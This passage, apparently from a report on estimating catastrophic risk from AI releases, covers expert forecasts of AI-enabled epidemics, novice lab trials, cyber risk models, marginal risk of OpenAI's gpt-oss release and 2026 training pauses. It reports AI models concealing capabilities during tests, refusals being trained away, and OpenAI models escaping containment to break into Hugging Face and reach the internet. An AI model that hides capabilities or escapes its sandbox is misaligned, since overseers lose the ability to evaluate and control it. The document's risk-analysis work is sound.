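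The safety record of older AI models is less reassuring about new ones than the record of older accelerators was about RHIC. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) notes that searches at Brookhaven and CERN had found no strangelets. Theory suggested that RHIC's higher energy would make them even rarer. With AI, greater capability usually makes serious misuse or loss of control more likely, so a weaker model's safety is little evidence that a stronger one will be safe.

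Unlike gold nuclei, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and criminals will look for new ways to misuse it after release. Running more tests of the same kind won't fix either problem. The analyst should therefore estimate the risk separately for each way the safety argument could fail. For example, suppose there is a 4% chance that testers overlooked a minor capability, which would add a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, and a 1% chance that the model concealed a dangerous capability, which would add a 1 in 20 risk. Concealment then accounts for more than 99% of the risk from a flawed argument, even though it is less likely.

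## Conditional probabilities in expert forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Analysts have no equivalent of RHIC's cosmic-ray record for estimating how much an AI model adds to the risk of a biological attack, so they usually have to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this. The organisers define an event precisely enough that anyone could later tell whether it happened, give every participant the same background, and collect probabilities separately so that nobody simply follows a confident colleague. In the Delphi version, participants then see each other's estimates and reasons and can revise their own.

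### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated capability. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

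| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. In the last row, AI companies prevent users from bypassing their models' refusals, and the law requires synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures remove about 90% of the increase in the influenza scenario, but a developer can't credit its own safeguards with the whole reduction, because part of it comes from the law.

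The second and third rows seem inconsistent. A high test score matters mainly because it suggests that AI could help people make viruses, yet the experts gave a slightly lower risk when told that AI had actually helped half of non-experts do so. The difference may be noise, but it is a reason not to rely much on the second digit of any of these figures.

A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey by the institute with 77 respondents. The event was slightly broader: 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%. A quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half alone covered a 200-fold range.

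When experts' estimates differ this widely, the method of combining them can determine the result. Suppose five experts give 0.001%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. Their median is 0.3%, their geometric mean is 0.17% and their ordinary average is 1.3%. An analyst who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average in an expected-utility calculation. But the 5% estimate accounts for more than three-quarters of that average, so the analyst should at least find out why that expert gave such a high estimate.

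### What the 1.5% conditions on

Suppose an expert gives a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk if AI passes the virology test. Her overall figure must be the average of the risks with and without a pass, weighted by the probability of each outcome. So she can't consistently think a pass is more than 20% likely, because at 20% the risk without one would already be zero. If she thinks a pass is 10% likely, her risk without one is about 0.17%. Her risk with a pass is then nine times her risk without one, although it is only five times her overall figure.

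The capability the test measures causes only part of that increase. If AI passes early, then probably AI is also improving quickly in general, more companies have strong models, and safeguards have had less time to catch up. An expert who learns that AI has passed gets evidence of all these things. A developer deciding on a release needs to know only the risk that the release itself would add.

Most participants had not expected AI to match the best team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts now implied a risk of about 1.5% for 2028. The institute ran its later survey after that result, yet the median was still 0.3%. The respondents were different people, and some may not have known about o3. Even so, the simplest explanation is that many experts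 expected matching the team to matter more in practice than it did.

### From a forecast to one release

To use the 1.5% in a release decision, the analyst has to account for the particular model, who can use it, what its safeguards stop and how long the release makes a difference. Only the first figure in the example below comes from the forecasts.

| Step | Assumed figure | Added probability so far |
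|---|---|---|
| Rise in yearly risk when AI has the capability | 1.2 percentage points | 0.012 |
| Share of the rise that depends on this release | 10% | 0.0012 |
| Time until similar help is available elsewhere | Half a year | 0.0006 |
| Share of misuse that gets past access limits and safeguards | 10% | 0.00006 |

The result, about 1 in 17,000, is below the break-even probability of 1 in 5,000 in the report's first example. If the developer published the parameters and users could remove every safeguard, the last step would no longer apply and the added probability would be 0.0006, three times the break-even level. So the choice between a hosted and an open-weight release depends on two invented percentages and an invented length of time. The second row is especially hard to estimate because it depends on what rivals' models can already do.

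The last row could also count the safeguards twice. If the experts gave 1.5% on the assumption that companies would keep their existing safeguards, that figure already includes some of the protection. An organiser can avoid this by stating which safeguards to assume and, ideally, asking for each probability with and without the release.

The break-even probability also depends on how many people the epidemic kills. The earlier figure assumed a million deaths, but the forecast covers any epidemic that kills at least 100,000. If an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the break-even probability would be ten times higher, and both forms of release would pass. The decision model therefore also needs a forecast of the likely death toll if deaths cross that threshold.

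### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides the best experimental evidence on one part of this chain. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

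Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though this difference could have been due to chance. The AI group also got further through the individual steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have somewhat reduced novices' chance of success, or more than doubled it.

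So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing it. Staff also supplied the materials and the laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial can't confirm or refute the epidemic forecasts, because they cover everyone who might cause an epidemic, including trained biologists and laboratories that have accidents. Most of the forecasts' conditions also describe capabilities that AI might gain, so weak results in the trial would be little evidence about the risk once AI is stronger. The record of actual epidemics will also be slow to show which forecasts are accurate. Getting through 2028 without a large human-caused epidemic is almost as likely under a 1.5% forecast as under a 0.3% one. Even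 fifty years without one would cut the odds in favour of the 1.5% forecast by a little less than half.

But the trial does bear on the virology test, because the AI group had access to o3, which had already matched the virologists. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. If having o3 and its contemporaries made so little difference to novices in a laboratory, a high score on the test is a weaker warning sign than the experts took it to be, at least for people who start with no skills.

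Forecasters had expected more participants to finish than did. Before the results, the median respondent in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. Virologists predicted 30% and 40%, while superforecasters came closest with 8% and 16%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Estimates also moved closer together, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some of the agreement may reflect conformity.

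Forecasters therefore expected AI to pass the test later than it did and to help people in a laboratory more than it did. These errors are in opposite directions and may partly cancel in a forecast of epidemics, but it would be unsafe to assume so. Even a panel that is well calibrated on trial results, so that results it calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, could be badly wrong about events a hundred times rarer.

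Newer studies have not filled the main gap, which is evidence from laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training could perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks with AI's help. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, and no plan was fully workable. As of October 2026, there seems to be no public laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, and no sizeable one of trained biologists, who are already closer to being able to cause an epidemic.

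### From a trial result to a yearly probability

Another way to get a probability is to split the event into steps and estimate each one. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for epidemics started by one person or a group of up to five. Righetti is also a senior author of the Hong trial. His model has six inputs:

- the number of people with a given level of training
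- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the effect of obstacles such as DNA screening and the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Under these assumptions, his estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths rises from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%). Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and the corresponding medians of their estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement provides less support than independent estimates would, because they filled in Righetti's model after reading his numbers. The larger study's similar figures of 0.3% and 1.5% also add little support, because the two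 studies define the event differently and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for Righetti's report.

A step model lets readers see which assumption matters. Righetti assumes that AI doubles the share of people who would try to make a virus each year, both among science graduates (from 0.03 to 0.06 per million) and among people without a science degree. With his central values, that assumption accounts for roughly half the increase in risk. A laboratory trial can't test it because it concerns what people want to do.

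A trial can test the 10% figure. The completion counts in the Hong trial give a rough 95% interval for AI's effect on the share of participants finishing the core sequence, from a decrease of 10 percentage points to an increase of 7. So mid-2025 models had probably not reached Righetti's threshold for laboratory skills, although the trial's tasks were not a full influenza project and eight weeks may have been too short.

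Righetti estimates that AI increases expected deaths by 12,000 a year, from 2,000 to 14,000, but both totals appear to be medians of his simulations, and an expected-utility calculation needs means. The upper tail is long, with 305,000 deaths at the 95th percentile when AI helps. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for products of uncertain factors, the means are about 8,000 and 58,000. The increase is then about 50,000 deaths a year, four times the published figure.

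Righetti covers only small groups of attackers and suggests treating the result as a lower bound on total biological risk at that level of AI capability.

### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

This method suits cyberattacks better because they happen every day. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett and colleagues, takes the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It links them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities in which the chance of one step can depend on another. A panel then estimates how AI would change each input.

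The panel needs some measure of what the AI can do. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), by Murray and colleagues, uses benchmark results. In a related procedure from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts consider an AI that can solve every test task up to a certain difficulty. They judge what else it could probably do, then give a best guess and a confidence interval for each step.

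Small errors in the estimates for each step compound when the estimates are multiplied. If an attack has four steps and each succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds 6% of the time. If AI raises each step's chance of success to 60%, the total is 13%, about double. But the estimated total also doubles if AI has no effect and the panel's estimate for every step is a fifth too high. The errors won't cancel if the same people make the same mistake at each step, for example by assuming that criminals are as good at using AI as the testers were.

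*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares two human panels that Murray and colleagues ran. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, with one panel consistently lower. The paper also tests panels of AI models playing experts. A panel of copies of Claude Opus 4.1 came within 12.8 points of one human panel, closer than the two human panels were to each other. Because the human panels disagreed, matching one of them doesn't show that the AI panel's estimates are right.

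The AI panels also misread a question about how much a ransomware victim pays, given that the victim pays at all. The information sheet gave a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five panelists in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000, instead of the $550,000. A risk model that then multiplied by the payment rate again would get about $50,000 per attack instead of the correct $165,000. Stating the quantity explicitly fixed the problem. Human panels can make the same mistake whenever a model contains conditional quantities, so organisers should ask participants to explain what they think a number means before using it.

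Analysts can easily rerun AI panels with different wordings, which makes the panels useful for finding such mistakes, but they are less useful for measuring uncertainty. In Barrett and colleagues' ransomware model for small businesses, human experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes as the assumed AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen what such systems can do. The AI panels did not. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, treats checking these panels against real outcomes as an unsolved problem. For cyberattacks, at least, analysts can check the early steps against incident data and reserve their doubts for the rare, very damaging attacks.

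### Scenarios that underwriters price

A step model starts with an event that somebody has already thought of, but in *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry more about events nobody has imagined. They propose a process in which one team writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes and insurance underwriters give each story a probability and a range of losses. Decision-makers combine the results, and the cycle repeats. Each round is meant to move some events from "never imagined" to "imagined but not yet seen".

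As in ordinary insurance, a scenario expected once in 1,000 years that would cost $500 billion adds $0.5 billion to expected yearly losses. To inform a release decision, the underwriter would price every scenario twice, with and without the release. If she estimates a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 with the release and 1 in 1,100 without it, the release adds about 1 in 11,000 to that probability. But that difference is smaller than the likely error in either estimate, so it would be better to ask her directly what the release changes and why.

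Carpenter and colleagues cite as precedent a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from a bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. Insurers know a good deal that is relevant to this estimate, such as which buildings they cover and what the workers inside earn. However, they assume in the exercise that the bomb has gone off, so it is evidence that underwriters can estimate their losses from an event that has never happened, but not that they can judge its probability.

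Underwriters also tend to share data and methods, so they may all be wrong in the same way. A detailed story can also seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which should help because the writers then can't argue for their own stories. Analysts would still have to merge overlapping stories before adding up their losses. They would also have to decide, without data, how much to add for the stories nobody wrote.

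### Loss of control

The step models above start with a human attacker, and analysts can study how many such people there are and what they have done. Loss of control is the event with the least usable data, because nothing like levels 3 or 4 on the earlier control scale has happened and there is no agreed list of steps that would lead there.

Surveys don't fill the gap. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of existential risk from AI, a broader category than loss of control. The median was 5%, the average was 16%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. AI models given the same question mostly answered between 3.5% and 16%. As with the copies of GPT-5.1 in *The Oracle's Gambit*, the models' agreement is probably not a sign of better evidence.

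The form of the question may matter even more. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the launch post for a long-run forecasting tournament, cites a test in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. People shown a percentage scale may pick a number between 1 and 99, and the commenter wonders whether experts would do the same. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

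Analysts often leave loss of control out of the calculation and deal with it through capability thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues recommended as the main tool for now. This is reasonable as long as the analyst states the omission next to the total, because readers will otherwise assume the probability of loss of control is zero. Incident reports, such as those California requires, may eventually give usable rates for the scale's milder levels. Extrapolating from these rates to the severe levels would be a guess, since a system that people can shut down within a month may have little in common with one they can never shut down.

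The other response is to test how much the missing number matters. If an analyst accepts the researchers' median of 5%, a single release would have to contribute 1/250 of that risk to reach the break-even probability of 1 in 5,000. The true share could easily be ten times larger or a thousand times smaller. The share needed is also lower than 1/250, because extinction would kill far more than the million people assumed in the break-even figure. No survey has asked researchers what share a single release would contribute, and their answers probably wouldn't mean much.

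## How much risk one more model adds, in OpenAI's open-weight release of 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI published the parameters of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Other companies had already published strong open-weight models, so some of the danger would have existed whatever OpenAI did. A release decision can change only the rest, which is the release's marginal contribution:

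P(catastrophe | release) − P(catastrophe | no release)

The second term must account for what rivals would do if the company withheld its model. OpenAI compared test scores to try to find out how much risk its release would add, but it published no estimate of either probability.

### What OpenAI tested

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that anyone with the parameters can train the refusals away. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They assumed that the attacker has skilled staff and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They easily removed the refusals without harming the model's general ability,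 then trained it further in each field.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether an attacker could train the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both. The table compares the altered gpt-oss-120b with other open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below High.

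| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Clearly better on one, level or slightly better on three |
| Biology, SecureBio's four tests | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking contests | 3 points worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

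Only the last column is relevant to marginal contribution. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public never had. They treated it as an upper limit on what attackers could get by tricking the hosted model. If gpt-oss scores below this version of o3, that is evidence that it falls short of High, but it doesn't show that attackers already had something as good as gpt-oss.

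Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so their comparison probably underestimates what attackers could already do with those models and overstates how much capability gpt-oss adds. But test scores don't show how many people can run a model. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end chip and gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB of memory, while DeepSeek R1 is several times larger. A model that is no more capable than its rivals could still add risk by reaching more attackers, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use might matter.

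The baseline also changed during the assessment. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally stronger than that model. Then two more open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and OpenAI concluded that they were good enough that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. Their release reduced the risk that gpt-oss would add, even though gpt-oss itself had not changed. OpenAI was right to use the new baseline, because nobody could withdraw those models.

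### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR reviewed how OpenAI looked for dangerous capabilities and did not judge whether the company should publish the parameters.

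METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so its classification seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which asks how to fix faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or its reasons for them. Outsiders could therefore check the tests but could not tell how close the results came to changing the decision.

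Even a published threshold would not give a decision analyst a probability, because, as the Hong trial suggested, a few points on a biology test could mean almost no change in the chance of an epidemic. OpenAI also did not estimate how much good the release would do, though it noted that open-weight models could help with healthcare in places where cost and privacy matter.

### Marginal risk as a policy idea

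The idea of judging open-weight models by the risk they add was already well known. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this "marginal risk" and give six steps for assessing it:

- Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
- Describe the risk that exists without open models.
- Describe the existing defences.
- Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
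- Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
- State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own analysis, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a considerable amount in faked sexual images of real people. For software flaws, they assumed that defenders would keep their advantage in tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. After Mythos Preview, an analyst would have to redo that part of the analysis.

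OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss covered the first step well and part of the fourth, but included little about defences such as DNA screening. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their steps are not a complete method for release decisions, because the steps don't weigh added risks against added benefits or consider the downsides of not releasing.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, adopted a similar approach in a report to the White House. In the *Background* chapter, NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, other technologies and open-weight models already published. The agency added that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another. It recommended against restricting open-weight models at that time, but wanted the government to keep watching for evidence that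 would justify doing so.

But NTIA saw that such evidence might arrive only after a release, since most research uses models that are already public. Hostile training by the developer partly solves this, because it can be done before release. It hasn't settled the larger question of how much risk open models add to that from closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey from August 2026, still treats the answer as unclear.

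### If a rival would release the same model

Suppose that once anyone publishes a model of a certain capability, the risk of catastrophe is 2%. A company has such a model, and if it doesn't publish, a rival will soon publish an equivalent with probability 0.9. The risk is 2% with the release and 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8%, without it, so the release's marginal contribution is 0.2 percentage points.

That figure leaves out the time before the rival acts. Suppose the danger is 1% a year and ends in two years, when better defences are ready. If the rival would publish after six months, the risk without the company's release is 0.9 × 1.5%, or 1.35%, and the marginal contribution is 0.65%. More than two-thirds of that comes from the earlier exposure. If the danger instead lasts for two years after the first release, holding the model back only postpones the danger, and the contribution goes back to 0.2%.

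The 0.9 must be the probability that the rival publishes if the company does not. Companies watch each other, and a rival might be less willing to go first. If the company's decision not to publish lowers the probability that the rival publishes to 0.6, the risk without the release is 1.2% and the marginal contribution, ignoring timing, is 0.8%. Forecasts that the rival will "probably publish anyway" often omit this effect.

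A rival whose release would cause the same harm would also provide most of the same benefit. In the earlier break-even example, a release brings the public $2 billion and a catastrophe costs $10 trillion. With a 0.9 chance of replacement, only a tenth of the benefit, or $0.2 billion, and a tenth of the risk depend on the company, so the ratio of risk to benefit is unchanged. Replaceability makes the company's choice matter less to the public, but it can't turn a bad release into a good one unless it removes more of the harm than of the benefit.

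For the company's owners, it can. Their profit doesn't go to the public if a rival releases instead; they lose it. Using the owners' figures from the earlier table, a $0.5 billion gain and a $500 billion loss, and a 0.99 chance of replacement:

| Whose values | Gain that depends on the release | Expected loss at an added risk of 0.02% | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's owners | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | +$0.4 billion |
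| Everyone now alive | $0.02 billion | $2 billion | −$1.98 billion |

A public-minded analyst can make a related mistake by reducing the risk to 0.02% but still counting the full $2 billion of benefit, which would make the release seem to break even.

### When two models are each enough

Suppose two companies have equivalent models, and either model alone is enough to create the whole 2% risk. Once one company has published its model, publishing the other gives attackers nothing new.

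| | Rival publishes | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes | 2% | 2% |
| Company withholds | 2% | 0% |

If the company and its rival both publish, together they add 2%, but each one's marginal contribution is zero because the other's release alone would have added the same 2%. Each company can truthfully claim that the other's release makes its own harmless, but only because both have published. Assigning 1% to each might be a fair way to divide liability, but neither could lower the risk by 1% on its own.

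Someone who can decide for both companies has to compare publishing both models with publishing neither. With the public's figures, publishing both carries a 2% chance of losing $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $200 billion. The benefit of two equivalent models is unlikely to be much more than the $2 billion from one, so publishing neither is far better. Adding up the two models' marginal contributions would not show this.

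How the companies can reach that outcome depends on how much they themselves stand to lose. If a catastrophe would cost each company's owners $500 billion, a company that publishes alone takes on an expected loss of $10 billion for a gain of $0.5 billion. Neither company wants to publish if it is confident that the other won't, so they mainly need a way to check on each other. If each company's owners could lose at most $20 billion, the expected loss is only $0.4 billion and each company would publish whatever the other did, so they would need an enforceable rule.

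Few models overlap this completely. If the two models were useful to entirely different attackers, and each created an independent 2% risk, publishing both would create a 3.96% risk, so each would add 1.96 percentage points to the risk from the other. The analyst therefore has to find out which attackers a second model would help, which can't be determined by comparing average test scores.

### Rising baselines

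Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, which is harmless if analysts measure every step correctly. If ten releases each raise the total probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, their contributions add up to 0.1 points, the full increase since before the first release. With the earlier figures, each release costs the public $1 billion in expected losses and brings $2 billion in benefits, so all ten are worthwhile.

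Developers who count small increases in risk as zero can miss a large total increase. On a biology test, for example, differences of less than five points might be due to chance. If each new model scored three points above the best existing one, every developer could report no significant advance, but after ten releases the best score would have risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues say some of their own results are uncertain by several points. They warn that a series of releases could gradually bring open-weight models to High capability without any obvious jump, and advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the risk each model adds.

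Developers could compare each new model both with the best open-weight model now available and with the best one from a fixed date, such as two years ago. The first comparison is the right one for a single release, because old releases can't be undone. The second would help a regulator see how much risk the whole series has added and decide whether to change the rules before the next release. It is also better to enter a small increase in risk in the decision model, with a wide range of uncertainty, than to enter zero.

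### The unilateralist's curse

Companies can release too much even when all of them care only about the public. If ten companies could each publish an equivalent model, the model becomes public as soon as one of them decides that publishing is safe. If publishing would do more harm than good, and each company independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

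"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity, which would discourage people in such situations from acting on their own judgment alone. For example, the companies could follow a majority vote. With the same error rate and independent errors, more than half of them would be wrong only about once in 7,000 cases. Real companies use similar tests and share assumptions, so their mistakes overlap. This makes the chance that at least one company errs lower than 65%, but it also makes voting less effective at preventing errors.

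The curse also affects how a company should read its own results. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous to publish, and that each company judges this correctly 90% of the time. A company that finds its model safe can be 90% confident that it is. If it then learns that two rivals with equivalent models independently judged theirs dangerous, its confidence should fall to 10%. But many developers keep their parameters private to make money, so their decision not to publish them isn't evidence of danger.

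*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their principle. A rule that lets any one company block the others would also create the opposite problem. If publishing would do more good than harm and each of ten companies had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 65% of the time. A majority vote avoids both problems better than letting each company decide alone or giving each a veto, if somebody can organise the vote and the losers comply.

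### How far behind open-weight models are in 2026

A developer deciding whether to publish a frontier model's parameters needs to know how long attackers would otherwise wait for an equivalent. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government track this lag, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from its index of general capability that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months on its hacking index as of October 2026, where the leading open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

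In the example where the danger is 1% a year for two years, the model's marginal contribution is 0.5% if the rival lags by four months and 0.73% if it lags by seven. In this range, the length of the lag matters less than whether anyone would publish an equivalent at all. We can't determine that from past lags, because they cover only companies that chose to publish. Past lags are also averages, and a model that catches up on an index may still be worse at the task an attacker cares about.

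Z.ai has become more cautious. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then gave wider hosted access, and published the parameters only after safety evaluations. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, so it is describing its own conduct here. If other open-weight developers did the same, the lag would probably grow.

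Tse and colleagues ask developers to analyse both the added risk and the worst case after hostile training. They want the strictest testing, with outside audits, for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter measures for models well below it. This saves effort, but a model with the same dangerous capability would get less scrutiny as closed models improved. A hosted frontier model also has filters and an owner who can withdraw it, so an open-weight model can add risk even when it is well behind the frontier.

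The framework limits this problem by setting red lines, which are outcomes that no release may make possible, however capable closed models are. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to lower their capability thresholds for open-weight releases and to review periodically whether small increases have added up. They give no probabilities. They leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing parameters makes it worse.

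### Whether added risk is the right test

A company that decides alone can change only the risk its own release adds. If equivalent parameters are already on thousands of computers, withholding one more set protects nobody and deprives users of whatever the new model does better. A developer that attributed the whole 2% to its own release would give up those benefits for nothing, and a regulator that did the same would restrict a new model while people kept using equally dangerous old ones.

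The best argument against the test is that every company in a group can pass it even when their releases are disastrous together. Each company must also forecast its rivals' behaviour, and a high chance of replacement makes its own release look less risky. Raising that chance from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the attributable risk by nine-tenths, and no company can tell those two probabilities apart. If the company then releases its model, nobody will find out what the rival would have done.

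Marginal contribution still seems the right measure for a company that can't influence the others, as OpenAI couldn't influence models already on the internet. For models that rivals have yet to publish, the company should show the result for several replacement probabilities, including a low one. A government that can bind all the companies should compare whole policies instead. A company may also have more influence than it assumes, since it can offer to withhold its model for as long as named rivals withhold theirs. It should include that offer among its options, because in the two-company example the offer could reduce the risk from 2% to zero without requiring either company to trust the other indefinitely.

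## What waiting costs and teaches, in the training delays of 2026

A developer can also reduce risk by changing how or when it trains a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed training in 2026 and explained why. Neither seems to have published a probability of harm or a dollar cost for its delay, so the probabilities and dollar amounts in the calculations below are assumptions.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and a grading system rewards good results. Many RL tasks let the model run code and use other software, so it can affect real computers long before the company releases it.

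### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and let each type of work resume once it met new security rules.

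On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next flagship model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also halted RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, but that some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

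Later that month, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, so OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and blocked internet access before resuming training.

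### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed an earlier stage, the pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

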